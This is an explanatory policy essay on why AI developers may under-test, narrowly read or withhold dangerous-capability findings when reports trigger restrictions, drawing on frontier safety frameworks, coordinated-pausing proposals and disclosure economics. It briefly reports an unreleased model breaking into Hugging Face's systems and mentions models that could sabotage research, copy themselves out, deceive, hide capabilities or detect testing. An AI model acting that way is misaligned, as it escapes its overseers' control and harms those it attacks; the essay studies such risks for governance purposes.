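# Keeping AI developers reporting when disclosure of a dangerous capability triggers restrictions

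## Capability findings and the restrictions they trigger

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. Most of these companies have published policies on what they will do when a model reaches a stated level of such an ability, and many promise to hold back training or release until they have safeguards in place. These policies depend largely on the developer's honesty, because the developer usually runs the tests, judges the results and bears the consequences. People designing rules for the industry therefore have to work out how to keep developers reporting what they find when a report triggers restrictions.

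*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it is inclined to do. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. It advises developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves. On that view, a capability result alone can stop a project before any harm has occurred and without proof that anyone intends harm.

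### From test to report

A developer chooses a test, draws out the model's performance, interprets the score, records a conclusion and tells an authority. Every step involves human judgement, as the example of a fictitious developer, Larkfield, shows. Larkfield is about to release a model, but its own policy requires it to halt if the model can break into many well-defended computer networks without human help.

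Larkfield's testers first have to turn that phrase into something they can count. They build forty simulated networks and decide in advance that twenty break-ins will indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly describes automated tests with "indicative thresholds" that the company sets in advance, and slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, that check them. The design of the test affects the result. Larkfield gives credit only for a complete attack, so a model that finds every flaw but fails at the last stage scores zero.

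Next the testers have to get the model to show what it can do. Its score depends on how many attempts they allow, what tools they attach, and whether they use a version trained to refuse harmful requests. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. OpenAI commits to testing with its strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses, and it treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model can do. Larkfield counts nine break-ins when it allows one attempt per network and sixteen when it allows ten. Two more weeks of work on the model's tools would bring the count to twenty-three, but the release date is close and the team stops at sixteen. Testing that draws out less than the model can do is called under-elicitation,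 and it can be unintentional.

Elicitation has been hard to specify in written rules. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company replaced specifics, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation, with a general requirement to match the effort of likely adversaries. Its reason was that particular methods go out of date.

The model succeeded in sixteen of the forty networks, below the threshold of twenty. But the logs show that in five of the others, the simulation crashed while the model was making progress. If the testers drop those five, the score is sixteen out of thirty-five, still under half. If they count all five as successes, it is twenty-one out of forty, which is above the threshold. OpenAI's reviewers would assess such a result using what the company calls "holistic judgment", which considers the soundness of the test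 as well as the score. That seems sensible, since under a mechanical rule the outcome would depend on a faulty simulation. But holistic judgment also gives a company in a hurry a credible way to dismiss a high score.

A finding is a developer's conclusion, from tests or use, that a model has reached a capability threshold. Larkfield's staff have to write down what they conclude, which could be a finding, that the model is below the threshold, that they cannot rule the capability out, or that they need more tests. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group chooses among similar options, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

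OpenAI has used the intermediate wordings in practice. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company considered this assessment preliminary and had not yet classified the model. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

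Larkfield's executives settle on "not reached, retest with the next model". All of these choices affect what an authority hears. Larkfield has made no finding, so a duty to report findings does not apply to it. The summary it publishes at release mentions improved cyber skills below the threshold, although an attacker with two weeks to spare could use the model for twenty-three break-ins. Nobody has lied, and Larkfield has concealed nothing, because concealment means withholding or misstating a finding that the developer has made and must report.

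A developer that finds a dangerous capability can still choose, within the law, when to report it, to whom and in what detail. Some reasons for restraint are good. Shevlane and colleagues warn that published results could show weapons programmes what is possible, and that news of a rival's progress could push competitors to rush their own releases. One option they suggest is for developers to tell each other when a model passes certain high thresholds and wait until deployment to share the rest of their results.

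### Thresholds and the commitments attached to them

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer's safety framework or a law requires it to act. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It counted nine with capability thresholds, nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI, for instance, had thresholds and some halting condition but no such commitment, which leaves the Larkfield route open. METR made this count before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

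OpenAI uses two capability levels, High and Critical. It may not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified them. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

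OpenAI may lower its own requirements under this commitment if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say publicly that it has done so, overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer.

When Astra came near the Critical level, the restriction was also narrower than a full halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until they met stricter security requirements. Other Astra training and evaluation continued because it already met those requirements. Some of these measures responded to a separate security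 breach, so it is hard to tell how much disruption the finding alone caused.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. The 2025 version had announced that an update would come before any model reached Critical. Even so, OpenAI was revising its own rules just as they began to restrict it.

Anthropic has moved further from a fixed trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment if a model was far enough from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were ready. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other developers from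 what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development.

Anthropic now firmly promises to delay only if it has a "highly capable" model, broadly one that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and one of two conditions about its competitors holds. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed, but only while it believes that it holds a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. In other cases, it says that it would "strongly consider" a pause. A capability finding may therefore lead Anthropic to publish a risk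 analysis without pausing.

A triggered restriction is a limit on training, internal use or release that follows from a reported finding. Restrictions on most products begin at release, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives reasons to restrict AI models earlier. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and a model used internally could sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use, since the risk of theft remains for as long as the trained model exists. These are strong reasons, but they also mean that an effective restriction limits research, where a delay hurts the developer most.

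### When one developer's finding stops the others

The restrictions described so far bind the developer that made the finding. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme in which the finding would stop its competitors as well. A model "fails" an evaluation, in their usage, when it shows a sufficiently dangerous capability. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
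2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses the development and deployment of similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safety precautions.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might sit higher than the danger threshold that started the pause.

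Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to trigger restrictions, and how alike two models must be to count as similar. They describe four versions of the scheme that differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who evaluates | Who enforces | Who tells other developers | Who decides on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers | The results become public | Each developer |
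| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, by contract | The developer | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

In "Coordinated Pausing", Alaga and Schuett propose that AI developers pause some of their work when a model is found to have dangerous capabilities. They think the law should eventually require such pauses, and they like the voluntary version least. For the nearer term they favour a mutual auditor, which would test the models of several developers that have agreed to pause if a model fails. They see this as a compromise between what would be good and what developers might accept. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's benefits.

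Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to pause work may be an illegal restraint of trade in the United States or the European Union. Having an auditor or regulator pass on the news might ease that problem. Manipulation is another obstacle, since a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and a lagging developer might want a pause to catch up.

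The argument about incentives is less settled than Alaga and Schuett suggest. They reason that because pauses are costly, developers will invest in safety to make sure their models pass. But a developer can also pass by training its model to the test, as they concede later in the paper, and Larkfield passed by stopping early.

Coordinated pausing remains a proposal. The passages that METR quotes from California's Senate Bill 53 require large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds for their own models. The quoted passages from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit its signatories to define risk tiers. Neither set of passages requires one company to pause when another finds a dangerous capability. These excerpts are too limited to establish that no law in force in late 2026 contains an automatic industry-wide trigger. Anthropic's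 policy of July 2026 hints that none does, because it describes third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers as the best way to carry out the company's recommendations, and that governance seems not to exist yet.

### Incidents and penalties

An incident is something a model did or that happened to it, whereas a finding concerns what a model could do. OpenAI had one of each in the summer of 2026. The incident was that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The conclusion about Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, was a finding. OpenAI treated the two as separate developments.

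The research literature often doesn't distinguish capability findings from incidents. Shevlane and colleagues use "incident reporting" for the sharing of worrying test results, and Alaga and Schuett call a failed evaluation an incident. The difference between the two matters a lot for a reporting rule because most existing duties cover incidents. If a model breaches a company's systems, the company may notice and complain. But a test score may exist only in the developer's files, and outsiders may never learn about it if the developer doesn't report it.

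A restriction differs from a penalty in that it contains a hazard rather than punishing a party for what it did. The legally required version of coordinated pausing would include both. The regulator could fine a developer that ignored the rules, but the pause would depend on what the model can do, so it would apply even to a developer that had tested thoroughly and reported at once, and to competitors that had done nothing wrong. An authority that wants more reports can offer to waive the fine, but if it also waives the restriction, the hazard remains.

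Alaga and Schuett write that a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. They acknowledge that a developer bound only by contract could decide to keep working and pay the fine.

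## Why a developer may test less, read results narrowly or stay silent

A developer that would rather pay a fine than pause its work can hide the finding that would trigger the pause, or avoid making that finding. Economists have studied similar choices since the early 1980s, mostly for firms that know more about their products than their customers do. Their work helps explain why a law that punishes only concealment may leave an authority no better informed.

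### The decision to report

Suppose a developer has already found a dangerous capability. Reporting it triggers a restriction that costs the developer an amount L in lost revenue and lost ground to competitors. If the developer conceals the finding, it has a probability p of being caught and paying a penalty F. The expected penalty is pF, so a developer that cares only about money will report if L ≤ pF.

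Suppose that Larkfield, the fictitious developer, has a clear finding this time. In this purely illustrative case, the restriction would cost it $3 billion, and concealment has a 30% chance of being discovered. The penalty for concealment then has to reach $10 billion before Larkfield reports, because 0.3 × $10 billion is $3 billion. With a penalty of $5 billion, the expected cost of concealment is only $1.5 billion, half the cost of reporting. If the chance of discovery falls to 10%, the penalty has to reach $30 billion. Few companies could pay that, and raising a fine beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence.

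F is the total the developer loses on discovery, so the fine can be smaller if the authority also imposes the restriction at that point. If the late restriction still costs Larkfield the full $3 billion, a fine of $7 billion is enough. A late restriction would probably cost less, though, since Larkfield would already have earned money from releasing the model.

A larger penalty can make concealment more attractive. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if he withheld an estimate of an asset's value that he had before the sale. The seller discloses less often when either the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. A plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation for a withheld estimate will pay more for the asset. A fine paid to the state would presumably not have this effect, but compensation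 paid to a developer's customers might.

### The decision to test

The developer first has to decide whether to test. Let q be the chance that its model has the capability, c the cost of the test, L the loss from the restrictions that a report would trigger, B what the developer gains from knowing the result, and N the expected penalty for not testing. B includes benefits such as the chance to fix a hazard before it damages the company. If the test always detects the capability and the developer always reports it, the developer will test if c + qL ≤ B + N.

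Larkfield thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model has the capability, so honest testing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $3 billion, or $0.6 billion. Suppose for simplicity that the test itself is free and that the knowledge is worth $0.4 billion to Larkfield. Without a penalty for skipping the test, Larkfield skips it, because testing would cost more than the knowledge is worth.

A developer willing to conceal a finding can lose less by testing, because if it makes one, it can choose the lower of L and pF. Its expected loss from testing is q times that amount. The table shows how Larkfield's choice changes with the two penalties.

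| Penalty F for concealment | Expected penalty N for not testing | Expected cost of testing | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Tests, conceals any finding |
| $5 billion | None | $0.3 billion | Tests, conceals any finding |
| $8 billion | None | $0.48 billion | Does not test |
| $10 billion | None | $0.6 billion | Does not test |
| $20 billion | None | $0.6 billion | Does not test |
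| $5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.3 billion | Tests, conceals any finding |
| $10 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.6 billion | Tests, reports any finding |

Larkfield stops testing once the penalty F passes about $6.7 billion, because the expected cost of a finding then exceeds the $0.4 billion that the knowledge is worth. A developer with a finding would start reporting at $10 billion, but by then Larkfield has stopped testing and has nothing to report. Doubling the penalty to $20 billion doesn't change this. Raising F alone therefore moves Larkfield from hiding findings to not testing. It tests and reports only if skipping the test also has an expected cost of at least $0.2 billion.

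Skipping a test because its result could trigger restrictions is wilful ignorance, the deliberate avoidance of knowledge that would create a duty or a burden. It can be worse for public safety than concealment. A developer that conceals a finding can still quietly strengthen the model's security or limit who uses it, but a developer that never ran the test doesn't know these precautions are needed.

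The penalty for not testing can be far smaller than the penalty for concealment, because it only has to cover the difference between the expected cost of testing and the value of knowing the result. A missing test is also easier to detect than a hidden result, since an authority can ask for the test records. If the authority caught four in five skipped tests, a fine of $250 million would be enough to induce Larkfield to test.

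However, a flat penalty like this works worst for the models most likely to be dangerous. A developer estimates q from earlier models and from partly trained versions of the new one. Suppose the knowledge is worth $2 billion to Larkfield if the model turns out to be dangerous and nothing otherwise, which gives the $0.4 billion above when q is 0.2. The gap that the penalty has to close is then q times $1 billion. An expected penalty of $0.25 billion is enough when q is 0.2, because the gap is $0.2 billion. When q is 0.4, the gap is $0.4 billion, so the same penalty is too small and Larkfield skips the test, even though it thinks this model is twice as likely to be dangerous.

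*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* examines a related problem, in which owners can investigate an asset before they sell it. Earlier research found that a duty to disclose produces the best outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed. The paper shows that this no longer holds if the owner knows more than the buyer before investigating, as AI developers usually do.

### Whether silence counts as bad news

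According to a well-known argument, none of this should matter much, because a firm's silence implies that it has bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that buyers will assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavourable. Every seller with better news than buyers assume then has a reason to disclose it, a process economists call unravelling.

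Suppose ten developers have each tested a model, everyone knows they have, and the models' danger levels run from 1 to 10, with one at each level. If all ten stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5. The developers at levels 1 to 5 look safer if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent is now 8, so the developers at 6 and 7 publish too. That raises the average to 9, and the developer at 8 publishes. The developer at 9 then does the same, and outsiders can infer that the one still silent is at level 10.

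The argument holds only if outsiders know that the firm has the information. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, and allowed for the possibility that a manager is silent because there is nothing to disclose.

The result changes if there are also ten developers that have not tested, with the same spread of danger levels, and outsiders can't tell them from the others. The developers at levels 1 to 5 still publish, followed by the one at 6, but then the process stops. The silent group now contains the ten untested developers, whose average level is 5.5, and the four at levels 7 to 10. Its average is about 6.4, so a developer at level 7 would look worse if it published. The most dangerous models stay hidden, and the developers that don't know their level look somewhat worse than they should.

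Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, build the same effect into their analysis of product safety. In their account, firms with bad news can stay silent because they may be mistaken for ignorant firms. Ignorant firms would like to prove their ignorance, but Polinsky and Shavell assume they can't, because a private auditor cannot establish that a company does not know something. They argue that the state has a better chance because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to witnesses, whose listeners may be unsure of the facts and whether the witness knows them.

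AI developers fit the uninformed case better than the original one. Outsiders may know that a company tested a model, but they rarely know whether it ran the test that would have found a particular capability, or how hard it tried. Unravelling also depends on buyers who punish bad news, but many customers may want a model precisely because it is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Pressure to disclose would have to come from someone who dislikes the news and can act on it, such as an authority.

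### How disclosure duties affect testing

A duty to report can discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical. They assume that testing costs nothing. If a seller is allowed to hide a bad result, it has no reason not to run a free test. Buyers know this, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result, and unravelling follows. Under a disclosure duty that sellers obey, a silent seller can't have tested, because it would have had to publish the result, so buyers can believe it when it says it doesn't know its product's quality. Matthews and Postlewaite also discuss whether the law should require testing as well as disclosure.

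Polinsky and Shavell drop the assumption that testing is free. In their model, each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn exactly how much harm that product causes. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish favourable results and suppress the rest. Mandatory disclosure makes them publish everything they learn, but it also leads them to acquire less information.

They give two reasons why a test result is worth less to a developer under a duty to disclose. The developer can no longer hide a bad result, and outsiders no longer suspect an untested developer of hiding one. Both effects appear among the twenty developers if each one's profit falls steadily as outsiders think its model more dangerous. Without the duty, outsiders rate an untested developer's model 6.4. A developer that tests will either publish a level from 1 to 6 or stay silent, so outsiders rate its model about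 4.6 on average. Testing therefore improves its rating by about 1.7 points. With the duty, outsiders rate an untested developer's model 5.5. They also rate a tested one 5.5 on average, because the developer has to publish bad results along with good ones, so it gains nothing by testing.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces a firm's gain from testing but doesn't eliminate it, because a firm that learns its product's risk can set a better price. A triggered restriction can push the value of testing below zero, because the developer loses L if it finds the dangerous capability and may gain nothing from a clean result. The developer would then avoid the test even if someone else paid for it. This changes if the developer needs a clean result before it may release the model. In the terms used for Larkfield, refusing release to an untested model has the same effect as a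 large N.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. The argument for voluntary disclosure is that firms test more and so publish more good results, which helps buyers choose safe products. This argument applies poorly to AI, where an authority mainly needs to know the bad results. Without a duty to disclose, developers might well test more, but they would still have no reason to report bad results.

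Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had favored a duty to disclose more firmly. He found that the freedom to keep quiet gives people too much reason to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. Polinsky and Shavell instead expect firms under a duty to disclose to gather too little information, because a firm captures only part of the benefit its information creates (exactly half, when demand falls in a straight line as the price rises). Dangerous capabilities look closer to this second case. If a developer discovers that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, most of the benefit of that discovery goes to people who will never be its customers.

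The product-safety results also depend on several other assumptions. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a firm starts out knowing no more about its product than the public does, and that the state can detect hidden information at least some of the time. Neither assumption is safe for AI developers. They also give each firm a different product, so one firm's result doesn't affect the others. Under the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed, one developer's result would affect the others. A pause that also binds competitors might lower L for the developer that makes the finding, since it would lose less ground to them. But it would also give every developer a reason to hope that nobody tests too closely.

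Polinsky and Shavell write that a duty to disclose would clearly be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this. Under one of the American safety rules they cite, a mattress maker has to show that its product withstands a flame for thirty minutes, but it doesn't have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic. An AI company that has to run a specific test could likewise pass it and learn nothing about what the test leaves out.

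### Weak tests and narrow readings

So far Larkfield has either tested fully or not at all. In reality a developer can choose how thoroughly to test, which weakens a penalty for not testing. With F at $10 billion and N at $0.25 billion, a full and honest test costs Larkfield $0.2 billion more than the knowledge is worth, so it prefers the test to the penalty. But if it can run a token test that the authority can't tell from a real one, it will choose that instead, because the token test finds nothing, costs almost nothing and avoids the penalty. Larkfield will then report to the authority that the model is below the threshold.

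*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a simulation to illustrate how much weak testing can miss. It ranks tests from 0 to 10 by the severity of the danger each can detect, and estimates how dangerous a model is by the highest level it demonstrably reaches. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the probability that testing misses this is e^(−A), where A is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. The less sensitive the tests are above the threshold, the more likely a developer is to miss that the model has crossed it.

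In one scenario, Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and let the model's true capability level rise to 10. If the tests are modestly sensitive at every level, they have just under a 10% chance of never detecting that the model crossed the threshold. That chance rises to 40% if sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, and exceeds 80% if the threshold lies in the poorly tested range. The numbers are invented, and the analysis assumes that tests never give false alarms, so these are not estimates for any real company. But they show that a developer can miss a threshold without rigging anything, just by neglecting the hardest tests, which are probably also the slowest and most expensive.

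Competition also pushes developers to test less. Bova and colleagues simulate an industry in which developers invest heavily in new tests early on, then cut back as the rewards for a fast release grow. The early tests keep estimates of danger accurate for a while, but later models exceed what those tests can measure, and a large gap opens between estimated and actual danger just past the threshold. The early accuracy could mislead people into thinking that the danger is well understood.

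A developer that has tested properly can still read the result narrowly. Larkfield required break-ins on twenty of forty networks, and its model managed sixteen. If the model's true success rate were exactly one half, and each network were an independent trial, it would still score sixteen or lower about 13% of the time. It would score below twenty about 44% of the time, and in three runs of the whole test, the chance of at least one score below twenty would be 82%. A team that keeps rerunning a test to "check" a high score will probably get a low one, and can then describe the high score as noise.

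Such a reading protects the developer because punishing Larkfield for concealment would require an authority to show that its staff had concluded that the model was over the threshold. They had recorded the result as inconclusive. Suppose this cuts the chance of a proven case from 30% to 5%. Larkfield would then report only if the penalty, F, reached $60 billion. With F at $10 billion, testing and reading the result narrowly costs Larkfield only $0.1 billion in expectation. It keeps the $0.4 billion that the knowledge is worth, and it also avoids the penalty for not testing because it has run a real test. Larkfield does better this way than by not testing, and $0.5 billion better than by reporting honestly.

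This can happen even if nobody at the company is cynical. Bova and colleagues describe, but do not simulate, how a team close to a deadline might dismiss a warning as a false alarm and then spend its remaining effort justifying the dismissal. New tests designed to support that dismissal would make the overall estimate worse. A penalty for deliberate concealment has little effect on people who have persuaded themselves that there is nothing to report.

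Vague public reporting makes a narrow reading of test results harder to challenge, because outsiders have little to check it against. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what companies had disclosed about their models, most of them from 2024. Meta's public account of its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Llama 3.1 was one sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious users but did not make clear whether the model's safeguards were on or off. Google's published tests of dangerous capabilities in Gemini 1.5 covered only versions with safeguards, whose refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI, by contrast, published results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. These models are now old, and none of this shows that a company hid a finding.

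Bowen and colleagues ask companies to state, at a minimum, whether a model crossed set thresholds. That would improve on a single vague sentence, but without a score it still wouldn't show how close the model came to a threshold. *Test Design*, an economics paper on sellers who choose what their own tests reveal, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate in such markets. A planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard products must pass.

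### Liability, accidents, reputation and staff

Some real pressures favour testing and reporting, even though Larkfield's figures make honesty seem unlikely. Most of these pressures make it more valuable for a developer to know whether its model is dangerous. Larkfield expected that knowledge to save it $2 billion if the model was dangerous, and the restriction to cost it $3 billion. If the saving were more than $3 billion, Larkfield would run a free and accurate test even with no penalty for skipping it, whatever its estimate of q.

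Liability for harm is the most direct way to raise that saving. Polinsky and Shavell find that if firms must compensate for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were, it no longer matters whether disclosure is mandatory. Buyers stop worrying about risks that the firm will pay for, and the firm wants to know about those risks because it must pay for the harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care, so firms take the required care, escape liability and have the same reasons to avoid information as before. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* similarly concludes that the choice between disclosure rules and liability depends on whether the firm faces substantial liability for harm to consumers.

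Even strict liability has limits when the risks are catastrophic. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives it no incentive to account for damage beyond that amount. Victims may be unable to show which company's model an attacker used. Liability can also discourage testing, because anyone who later sues can use a record of a worrying result as evidence.

*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm whose value changes over time and which risks litigation if it fails to disclose unfavourable information. The risk crowds out disclosures of good news, and Marinovic and Varas argue that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors. As the title suggests, silence can be reassuring under such a regime. An authority should be slower to take comfort from an AI developer's silence, since the developer may be silent because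 it never ran the test.

Accidents can hurt a developer even if nobody sues, and even before release. For instance, OpenAI lost training time and was embarrassed because of the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer that expects such losses has a selfish reason to test. It has much less reason to tell anyone else, because it can use what it finds to protect itself without disclosing it.

Reputation has a less predictable effect. Customers, investors and governments may punish a company they catch hiding a danger, which raises F without any change in the law. Announcing a dangerous capability can also advertise how powerful a model is. OpenAI published its finding about Astra even though its own framework attached restrictions to such a finding. The simple calculation gives little reason to expect this from a company facing a large L and a small F. Perhaps L was lower than it seemed, the reputational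 gains were higher, or the people in charge cared about more than money.

Staff who took the job because they worry about AI can refuse to cut a test short or to sign a conclusion they don't believe. They also make concealment riskier. If ten people know about a finding and each independently has a 3% chance of revealing it, the chance that it comes out is about 26%. With twenty people it is about 46%, and the penalty Larkfield would need to face to deter it from hiding the finding falls from roughly $11.4 billion to $6.6 billion. This gives executives a reason to keep the testing team small.

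## Four positions on how to keep developers reporting

People who want developers to report dangerous capabilities disagree about which part of Larkfield's calculation to change. They propose punishing concealment, making reporting less burdensome, getting the information from someone else, or softening the restriction that makes a finding so damaging to the developer. The four approaches are compatible, and some people support several, but each rests on a different view of why developers keep quiet.

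### Compel reports and punish concealment

Supporters of compulsion argue that voluntary promises are weak because a company can publish a careful safety policy, take credit for it and ignore it once it becomes expensive. California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which makes such policies binding. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, the bill requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

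SB 53, California's AI safety law, lets each company write its own safety plan, so a company that breaks its plan has little excuse. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Johnston says a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and communicate honestly about it, though it may change the plan as needed.

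Johnston was criticising OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it had relied on proxy tests and its own experts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

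OpenAI had published the finding. The dispute was about what the finding required it to do, which depended on a further judgement about the model that OpenAI also made itself. Supporters of compulsion can fairly answer that the law allowed critics to ask the state's attorney general to act, when otherwise they could only have complained. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

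Fairness is another argument for a legal duty to report. A developer that reports honestly is restricted while a silent competitor carries on. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) observe in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may be reluctant to share safety information without assurances that their competitors will be similarly exposed. A legal duty can provide that assurance, at least among developers subject to the same law.

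Kolt and colleagues would penalise negligent as well as deliberate misreporting, which they expect to give companies a strong reason to set up proper reporting processes. This could help with the narrow readings that protected Larkfield, because an authority would only have to prove that a careful team would have said the model was over the threshold, not that the testers privately believed it was. SB 53 is more lenient. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

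### Make reporting cheap or rewarding

Kolt and colleagues, a group of academics and policy researchers including Google DeepMind staff, acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They add that developers may also keep quiet because a report could reveal trade secrets, damage the company's reputation or help somebody sue it. They try to remove these deterrents one at a time.

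Under their plan for a voluntary system, governments would receive details of how developers built and deployed their models, while competitors and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. Competitors could receive reports without the developer's name, but trusted government bodies would normally know which developer submitted them. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives them a reason to join.

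The plan includes something like a bond. Developers would pay in before joining and get the money back in stages if they took part in good faith. Kolt and colleagues don't specify how much developers would pay or who would judge their good faith. Suppose Larkfield pays in $1 billion and gets back $250 million a year. If the scheme's administrators catch it hiding a finding in the first year, they can keep the whole $1 billion without having to collect a fine. But with a 30% chance of discovery, the bond adds only $0.3 billion to the expected cost of concealment, a tenth of what the restriction would cost Larkfield. By the fourth year only $250 million is left, so the bond deters least when Larkfield's models are probably most capable.

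If reporting becomes a legal duty, Kolt and colleagues would add liability safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from their reports. They suggest modelling these on existing rules in environmental and financial regulation. They would also fund government staff to help developers make disclosures. If a report would expose Larkfield to $0.6 billion in lawsuits on top of the $3 billion restriction, the penalty for concealment would have to reach $12 billion to make Larkfield report. A safe harbour would bring that back down to $10 billion, but it would not reduce the cost of the restriction, which is most of what Larkfield would lose by reporting.

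The best reason to reduce what developers risk by reporting is that their reports could become more informative. A company that expects restrictions will probably send the minimum its lawyers advise. If it had less to lose, it would be more likely to mention crashed simulations, unfinished work on tools and near misses, which no law can list in advance. The information Kolt and colleagues want developers to share includes near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

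*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in September 2024, discusses systems that collect accounts of harm after a product's release. It cites evidence that people often fail to report even when required to, for instance after adverse reactions to vaccines. It concludes that reporting may work better for "common interest risks", which reporters themselves want addressed, or when authorities combine it with safe harbours or other incentives.

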